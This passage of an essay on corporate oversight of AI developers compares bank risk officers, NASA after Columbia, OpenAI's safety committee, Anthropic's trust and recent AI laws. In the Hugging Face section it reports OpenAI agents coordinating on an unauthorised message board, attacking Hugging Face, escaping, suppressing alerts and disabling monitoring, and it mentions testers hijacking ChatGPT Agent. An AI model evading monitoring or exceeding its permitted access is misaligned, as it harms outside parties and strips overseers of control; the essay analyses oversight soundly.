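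Selection is again a problem, because a cautious chief executive might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, and the officer would then get credit for the chief executive's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by following the same groups over time, which removes lasting differences between them. But a board that became more cautious one year could still have changed both the risk officer's standing and the group's investments.

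The score also combines rank, pay and the work of the board, so it can't isolate the effect of the reporting line. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid examined the reporting line more directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had higher returns during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This supports a separate reporting line, but the comparison has the same weakness because the banks chose their own structures.

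If standing matters as much as Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest, an outsider would want to know both who Jain's boss is and how Jain's total pay, including shares, compares with that of the senior researchers whose models the safety teams check. The base salary in OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness isn't enough to make that comparison, because much of the pay at the top of this industry comes in shares.

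A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans fail, so its board has a financial reason to want a strong risk officer. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who own no part of the company that developed it, which would give that company's board less reason to pay for someone who slows down its launches.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA tried to build an independent check into an engineering organisation. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

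The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. It also found that the programme's managers, who were responsible for its costs and schedule, could waive technical requirements. These managers had a reason to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, because earlier shuttles had survived them and a full investigation would have delayed flights.

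The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority would be able to waive the standards, so it could refuse a waiver that programme managers wanted. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The recommendation therefore went further than a new reporting line.

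NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer and gave selected specialists formal responsibility for particular technical subjects. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, soon moved much of the authority into the engineering departments of NASA's field centres, which supply engineers to its programmes but don't work for the programme managers. The engineers could stay close to the work, and their managers outside the programme could support them in a dispute. Safety and medical staff had similar lines of authority.

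The new system had a difficult test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

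One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a shuttle can fly safely even when the risk is too high. But the process was better than it had been for Columbia. Scolese and O'Connor stated their objection before the launch, to the person who could stop it, and Griffin took public responsibility for going ahead. Their independence got them a hearing, but they couldn't prevent the launch, and Griffin's schedule still influenced the decision.

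An AI developer could copy the arrangement at NASA's field centres. Safety researchers would work beside the people training a model and see the same results every day, while someone outside research set their pay and promotions. This would take more money and more experts, and the outside manager would need enough technical knowledge to recognise good safety work. An internal audit team could check that the arrangement worked as promised.

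OpenAI could get some of this benefit without undoing its merger. It could give the head of safety systems a formal right to take a disagreement with Chen to Altman and the board's safety committee, and require whoever overrules the objection to give written reasons. OpenAI's employees can already report a suspected breach of its framework, but a head of safety may think a model is unfit for release even when nobody has broken a rule.

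## Can a board check decisions that only management can explain?

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, and at OpenAI some of them can stop a model's release. But most directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about a model from the people who want to launch it.

Even an accurate report can lead directors to approve something they have misunderstood. Suppose managers tell the board that a new model completes 12% of a set of hacking tasks. That sounds reassuring to directors who have never run such tests, but one who had would ask how many attempts the model got, because a real attacker can keep trying. If the model had a 12% chance of completing a task on every attempt, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 72% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because a model fails some tasks however often it tries, but it could still be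 far above 12%.

Managers can also leave things out of what they tell the board. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from the American company Blue Bell killed three people, and a shareholder sued the directors. According to the complaint, managers had received alarming test results for years while the board heard mostly good news about food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board allegedly had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report such results. OpenAI, also a Delaware corporation, has a safety committee, so the harder question is what managers report to it.

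A chief executive may tell the directors less if they are likely to interfere. In the theoretical model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, a chief executive who tells the directors more gets better advice but also gives them more reasons to interfere. The model doesn't measure how often chief executives withhold information, but it suggests that a committee with a veto also needs its own ways to find things out.

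### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, the month Jan Leike resigned. OpenAI (2024) said four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. The other members were the company's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for OpenAI, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Some members were in charge of the safety tests, so they understood the tests very well but were poorly placed to check them.

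In September 2024 OpenAI replaced this group with an independent committee under Zico Kolter. Altman left the group, apparently to address concerns about conflicts of interest, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). Taylor and the five technical heads left too. The new committee could delay a release, and OpenAI said the committee had already reviewed the safety assessment of the reasoning model o1. It had more independence and power than the old group, but Kolter was its only AI researcher.

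| Member | Background | Seat on the company's own board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; studies how to attack and defend AI models | None, but may attend its meetings |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora and a former chief technology officer of Facebook; on the board that fired Altman in 2023 | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general who led US Cyber Command | Yes |
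| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, formerly general counsel of Sony | Yes |
| Paul Christiano, from September 2026 | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Non-voting observer |

OpenAI has two boards because it restructured in October 2025. It turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change in return for safety commitments.

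A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee inside the Foundation. It provides for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's thresholds, and OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to that authority. The chair can't be a director of the company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same terms.

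The chair's right to information covers only what the company's directors receive. Kolter gets everything they regularly receive, and any further safety information that somebody shares with them. If managers keep a bad result from the directors, this clause doesn't entitle Kolter to see it. The committee can still ask for more, but it has to know what to ask for.

### What the committee has done

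Critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. At about the same time, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, citing confidentiality (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

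In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He also said there had been no pushback. His testimony appears in a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring and had little reason to flatter the committee.

Kolter's answer is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives. But he didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted, at least in the testimony the campaign quotes. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the delays mattered little to them. A refusal that made the company miss an important launch while a rival was ahead would be a stronger sign of the committee's independence.

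GPT-6 Astra could have been such a case. Given its approval right, the committee must have cleared the September release or at least chosen not to stop it. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not yet updated its Preparedness Framework to specify the safeguards a model at the Critical level needs. The committee therefore had no published standard for judging Astra's safeguards, and would have had to rely more on management's view of whether they were enough.

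### Staff, testers and the Hugging Face attack

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to trial coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026). The committee's members all serve part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to make grants. There is also no public sign that the committee has its own testers. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization".

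If the committee asked for staff, OpenAI's managers probably couldn't refuse for long. The California memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. But most of that board's members also sit on the company's board, and employees lent to the committee would eventually return to the managers whose work they had checked. The Foundation could avoid this by hiring its own people. Ten testers at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, about 1% of the $1 billion or more that the Foundation planned to spend in the year from March 2026.

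The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why it matters whether a board can check management's technical decisions. Not For Private Gain's review draws on OpenAI's own disclosures for much of its timeline. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI did not realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until about a week afterwards.

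It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. But even honest managers couldn't have reported an attack they hadn't noticed. The attack took place during testing, so stopping a release could not have prevented it. The committee's authority covers model development, but the members could have used it in time only if somebody had told them in June that an apparently minor fault deserved their attention.

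Information can also be wrong or incomplete before any employee reads it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A director who asks for the monitoring records may then get an incomplete record, even if management hands over everything it has.

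California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the attack in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the company and the Foundation, whose committee he had accepted as a safeguard a year earlier. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

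### A second source of information

If a worrying test result has to pass through four people before it reaches the committee, and each passes it on intact nine times out of ten, the committee will learn of about 66% of such results. If outsiders independently find half of all such results and report them directly to the committee, it will learn of about 83%. So a second channel can be useful even when it is much less reliable than the first, as long as the same managers don't control both.

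OpenAI's new embedded assessors, from four outside organisations, could provide such a channel. But critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the assessors' access is narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

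That last rule could discourage the people the committee most needs to hear from, such as an engineer who has doubts about a launch and doesn't want managers to know about the conversation. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. The programme would help the directors most if the assessors could also report to them privately, before a release.

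### Paul Christiano as an overseer

Christiano announced on 9 September, six days after Astra's release, that he was joining the Foundation's board and its safety committee. OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. Shortly before the deadline it had not yet named one, and Christiano appears to fill that role.

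Few people have a stronger technical record for the job than Christiano, who would know what to ask about the 12% score. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team examined GPT-4 before its release and later became a separate organisation, METR. He has also worked on testing models for the US government.

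In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He called these numbers subjective and said they did not come from a precise model. He worries most that AI systems will soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, while reinforcement learning may teach them to pursue rewards by undermining human control. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

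Outsiders rarely know what a director believes about a company's risks before they start voting on them. Christiano had put his views in writing, so he would find it awkward to approve a dangerous release without a good reason. But he gave no rule for when he would vote to stop one. Someone who puts the risk at 15% might block a release, or might allow it so as to keep their influence over the next one. He wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing its safety practices.

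Christiano also argued that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee doesn't yet meet that standard, since the public knows of its two formal delays only because of a lawsuit. It would be an early sign of his influence if the committee regularly published a list of the releases it had delayed and why, even if the list left out technical details that could help attackers.

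Christiano's government post created a conflict of interest. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests OpenAI's models, and an adviser to the testers shouldn't also oversee the company they test. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's testers built an attack that combined these flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and it worked about half the time.

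The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but as he takes on a role checking OpenAI, CAISI loses one of its best-qualified people for judging tests of any company's models.

His years at OpenAI are a weaker reason for concern. He left in 2021, so he isn't judging his own recent decisions. But some of his former colleagues may still work there, and the company still uses the kind of training he helped to invent. He criticised reinforcement learning in his statement, which suggests he isn't too attached to it. Neither he nor the Foundation said in their announcements whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI from his time as an employee. The public should know that about anyone who can delay the company's products.

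### What a small pool does to independence

Christiano's career overlaps with those of many people he might have to judge. He wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper that helped to establish the method of training on human feedback, with five others, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic; Leike, who works there now; and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. METR, which grew out of Christiano's non-profit, is one of the four organisations with embedded assessors at OpenAI. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which sells security testing for AI models.

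None of this is evidence of misconduct, but a reviewer may go easier on former colleagues who could be future employers. People who learned the subject together may also share blind spots, which are harder to fix because disclosing a friendship or selling shares doesn't change what somebody thinks to look for.

A small field has some advantages too. Experts know one another's reputations, and someone who approved a reckless release would lose the respect of people whose opinion matters to them. Complete outsiders would be more independent but might accept the 12% score without questioning it. A sensible compromise would be to combine AI researchers with people who have investigated failures in other fields, such as aviation or computer security. Even though these investigators may not understand how a model works, they know how people in an organisation come to justify ignoring a warning.

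### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has put its outside overseers one step further from its models. It announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023 as five people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors. They were to elect one director at first, then two, and eventually a majority of the board, as time passed and the company raised more money.

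Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, in consultation with the company. Investors therefore can't replace a trustee for being too cautious, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Christiano was the only machine learning researcher among the first five trustees. The others were Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, and three leaders of non-profit groups, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. The Trust lost its main technical expert in April 2024, when Christiano left to join the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. He has since partly left the government for OpenAI. In 2025 the trustees added Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist.

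Trustees may not need to understand a model in detail, because their job is to choose directors who can. In 2024 the Trust elected Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent and a co-creator of Kafka, a widely used system for moving data between programs. In 2025 it elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who has a master's degree in computer science. Both can follow a technical argument, but neither built his career on training or testing AI models. The other directors then were Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, an investor, so the board's leading expert on frontier models was Amodei, the chief executive it was supposed to oversee.

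Anthropic's 2024 safety policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to tell the board and the Trust when they judged that a model had not crossed a danger threshold, and to share the report behind that judgement. Directors with little experience of testing models could check that the report existed and ask whether anyone had disagreed, but they would need help from someone outside management to judge whether the testers had tried hard enough.

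Unlike OpenAI's committee, the Trust also can't stop a release itself. It would have to persuade its directors to act, or replace them. That may work well for changing a company's direction over several years, but it is too slow if a launch is a week away. The Trust's main advantage is that its members, unlike the committee's, don't also sit on the company's board.

### Directors who understood the risk and took it

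One possible solution is to put more experts on the board, and banks tried something like it before the financial crisis of 2008. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson studied the independent directors of American banks, meaning those who didn't work for the bank. Directors counted as financial experts if, for example, they had worked in banking, run a company's finances or taught finance.

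Minton and her colleagues found that banks with a larger share of financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis, by both balance-sheet and market measures. These banks did slightly better before the crisis, although that relationship was weak, and clearly worse during it.

The study can't entirely rule out that banks already planning to take more risk recruited people who understood complicated investments. Minton and her colleagues did check whether powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans, and concluded that this did not explain the results. They think the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time.

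An example shows how an expert could reach that conclusion. Suppose a bank's shareholders have $10 million at stake, and the bank can make an investment with an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $40 million. The investment loses $5 million on average. But the shareholders can lose only their $10 million, and the bank's creditors or the government will bear the rest, so the shareholders gain $10 million on average. A director who didn't understand the investment might reject it out of nervousness, while an expert acting for the shareholders would approve it.

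Experts can also be wrong about the risk itself. If the directors learned to value mortgages with the same methods as the bank's managers, they will probably find the managers' calculations convincing and miss any mistake both groups make. Being able to follow the argument may then make them overconfident.

However, Harald Hau and Marcel Thum's 2009 study of 29 large German banks found that those whose supervisory boards had less financial experience lost more in the crisis. The two studies cover different countries and kinds of bank, and neither can fully separate the directors' influence from other characteristics of the banks that chose them. How a board uses its knowledge seems to depend on whose interests it serves and how it expects things to go wrong.

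At an AI developer, a technical director may also be excited by the research, or may have spent years defending the tests a release depends on. Shareholders' profits could sway the vote too, so OpenAI's commitments require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. But the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, so a costly delay could reduce what the Foundation can later give away. Two directors who joined both boards in July also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

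A board choosing a technical director should ask candidates about more than research. It could ask which test result would make them vote against a launch, and whether they have ever opposed a project they had wanted to succeed. After the appointment, it could record the director's votes and reasons so that a later inquiry could compare what the director knew with what they approved.

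## What do laws and voluntary commitments ask of the people in charge?

A board can question a candidate closely and record how each director votes, but it usually doesn't have to. A government could require a developer to name the person responsible for a dangerous model, require that person to be competent, or send someone to check. Regulators do all three for certain posts in banking and aviation. The rules for AI developers make some executives responsible and increasingly provide for checks, but they contain almost nothing about those executives' competence.

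### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could do harm on a very large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, but they may choose another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

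The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories of the Code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it isn't bound by the Code.

Commitment 8 is the most relevant text here, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full. Signatories promise to divide responsibility for systemic risk clearly among their board, executives and staff. The Code describes four responsibilities and suggests who could hold them.

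| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and watching the owners, and carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
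| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether all this is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate |

A signatory can presume that it has met the requirement if it adopts this division to the extent that suits its risks. It may divide the work differently, but would then presumably have to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, that its arrangement is good enough.

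Under the Code, therefore, the people who run research own the risk, since their work creates it, but somebody with no research or products to run has to monitor them. Some existing arrangements fit this badly. Mia Glaese is OpenAI's vice president of both research and safety, and Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer while he was its chief science officer. If either were the only executive monitoring the risk, their company couldn't rely on the presumption, though either company may have named someone else for the purposes of the Code.

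Commitment 8 does not require any of these executives to have a degree, experience or other qualification. The owners of the risk should be "suitable", but the commitment does not include a test of suitability.

The Code is much more demanding about the people who test the models. A testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Suggested evidence includes a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; a published test that the person designed; or three years' work in a directly relevant field. The team should also have enough time, for example at least 20 working days for most risks. Some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week in 2025, shortly before the Code appeared.

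The Code requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. A signatory can go without them if a new model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if the signatory starts looking early and still can't appoint anyone qualified. A well-qualified team could find that a model is dangerous and report this to a head of product who has never run such a test, and the Code would allow that person to be responsible for the risk.

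There is a case for treating testers and leaders differently. A tester's work is narrow enough for a list of qualifications to describe, but a leader also needs judgement and a willingness to hear bad news, which no degree certifies. A strict rule requiring doctorates would have kept Alexandr Wang out of his job at Meta, where the models have improved a great deal. But the Code could have required each company to explain in writing why it considers an executive suitable, which would exclude nobody and give the regulator something to examine.

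Signatories also promise enough staff, money, information and computing power to everyone who holds one of the four responsibilities. This would cover the kind of problem Jan Leike raised when he said his safety team at OpenAI struggled to get computing power. It could also help a board committee that has no testers of its own.

The commitment also covers company culture. The Code's examples of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report a risk to the authorities. Such a survey would be one of the few measures of how a company's leaders receive bad news, and an executive would find it hard to fake. But it is only an example, so a signatory could choose other indicators.

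The AI Office checks signatories from the outside. They must describe in their safety frameworks how they have allocated responsibility, notify the office of those frameworks, and give it a report on each model, almost always without redactions. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, so after an incident the office could ask who decided what. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

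Whether this check works depends on the people doing it. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff in 2025 but thought there were far too few of them. They supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and advised the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which headhunts technical experts and pays them much more than usual government salaries. They also warned that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

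### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their employees use.

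SB 53 requires the company's framework to describe its internal governance, but not to name a responsible executive or show that anyone is qualified. The framework also has to describe how the company uses outside assessors, but this doesn't oblige the company to hire one.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a company's own framework. The sum is also small for these companies. Meta expected to invest at least $130 billion in 2026, or about $1 million every four minutes. Under the European rules, a developer with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion.

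Since SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own promises, they can reduce their risk of a fine by promising less. If a company says it may invite outsiders to test its safeguards, rather than promising a test every year, it can hardly break its word by skipping one. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of what it publishes. This shows how easily a company can make such a change, though it isn't evidence that the penalties weaken frameworks, because SB 53 was not yet law.

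The most useful part of SB 53 for directors may be its rules on employee reports. Large developers must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. The board can therefore hear about dangers even if managers don't mention them. But a quarterly report could come too late. In 2026, OpenAI missed warning signs only a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

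New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. That comes closer to naming somebody than California's SB 53 does, though the bill set no qualifications for these staff. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to the California law. Under the agreement, developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its officials have experience asking who in a company is responsible for what.

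Another Californian bill, AB 1405 from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. The state would then have a list of auditors and a record of complaints, though enrolling is not the same as passing an exam. Outsiders could look up who audited a model, but there would be no similar list of the executives whose work the auditors examine, including those who approve a model's release.

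The practical reason for this is that an auditor sells the same service to many clients, who need to know whom to trust, while a company chooses its own executives and suffers if it chooses badly. But people outside the company can suffer too, and they have no say in the choice.

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

SB 53 makes it important to know what the companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had agreed at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish them. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had made the same promise but not kept it.

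The study used 65 criteria based on risk management in older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores.

Governance made up a quarter of the total. Within it, decision-making counted for 25%, while audit, oversight, and advice and challenge counted for 20% each. Culture counted for 10% and openness to outsiders for 5%. The table gives the scores for three kinds of check and for culture, and its last column gives the overall governance score.

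| Company | Board committee | Internal audit | External audit | Culture | All governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% | 63% | 49% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% | 90% | 47% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 50% | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 23% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% | 58% | 16% |
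| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 25% | 7% | 7% |

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, placed second. Its high score deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

No company reached 50% for governance, and the median was 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 75%, which was the largest gap in the study. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI developers don't need to invent these practices, and mostly lack the will to adopt them or haven't got round to it. On harder technical questions, such as how to measure a model's risk, good practice may not exist yet.

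Few of the frameworks made it clear who was responsible. Microsoft scored highest on naming an owner for each risk, with 75%, while OpenAI and Meta scored 10% and Google DeepMind 0%. Only Anthropic scored above 25% for having an executive risk officer, thanks to its Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether that officer was meant to make the decisions or to challenge them. The governance criteria don't cover the qualifications of the people in these posts.

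The scoring of oversight is open to question because companies get credit for having more bodies, regardless of what those bodies can do. Half of the score depended on a board committee and half on a governing body outside the board. OpenAI scored 90% on the first and 0% on the second, averaging 45%, while Anthropic scored 25% and 75%, averaging 50%. Anthropic came out ahead even though OpenAI's committee can stop a release and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't.

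The scores for culture reflect even less of what happens inside a company. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate against whistleblowers. xAI came second to Anthropic, partly because it did promise to protect them. But xAI had also committed to sharing its test results, and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

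A company may also be more careful than its framework suggests. Until September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might review its safety plans. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", which lowered its score. The councils may have continued to meet, but outsiders can no longer cite the framework when asking whether they reviewed a particular model.

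Some of the frameworks have changed since they were scored. Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the versions in force that November, which dated from April (OpenAI), May (Anthropic), July (Meta), August (xAI) and September (Google DeepMind). Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and has revised the new one several times, so its scores are for a policy it no longer uses. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic at least explained its reasons at length, which xAI and Google did not do when they weakened their frameworks. OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and announced a rewrite of its main framework in August.

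### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI.

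The two-page document describes four layers of control. The first is the company's internal controls, which monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use. The company should also make sure that the models don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that problems are fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team, and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

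The best part of this design is that the external auditor reports to the directors, so they don't have to rely on the chief executive's account of a safety review. OpenAI's directors relied on such an account in 2022.

But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, Business Standard reported. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so they will help decide what their own examinations involve. Neither Business Standard nor Mascellino mentions any qualification that the internal team, the auditor or the committee must have, so a company might be able to fill all three with people who have never tested a model.

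The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs. An auditor may check only that a company followed its own procedures, while an evaluator may try to get the model to do something dangerous. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could find that the company had followed its procedures even if its model's safeguards didn't work.

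The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though according to the text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Six well-known people signed it, which is a more personal commitment than anything in SB 53, but they face no penalty if their companies ignore it.

The 2025 scores roughly show how much each signatory had to change. Nvidia's framework scored zero for internal audit, external audit and a board committee, and Meta's scored only 10% for external audit. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10% for each kind of audit and zero for a committee. Anthropic's promise of outside review was fairly strong, but its policy didn't make any board committee responsible for risk. OpenAI's framework included a committee but no internal audit. Any of these companies may have had unpublished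 checks.

OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators strengthened the third layer, and the company's Safety and Security Committee already did much of what the fourth layer requires. Anthropic's trustees are also independent, but they are not a committee of the board, which is what the accord describes.

Each signatory could show that it has kept its word by publicly naming the leader of its internal checking team, its auditor and the members of its committee, and briefly describing each one's experience. This would take a page and reveal nothing useful to a rival or an attacker. It would also help show whether these people are competent, which the rules mostly don't cover.

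### The rules compared

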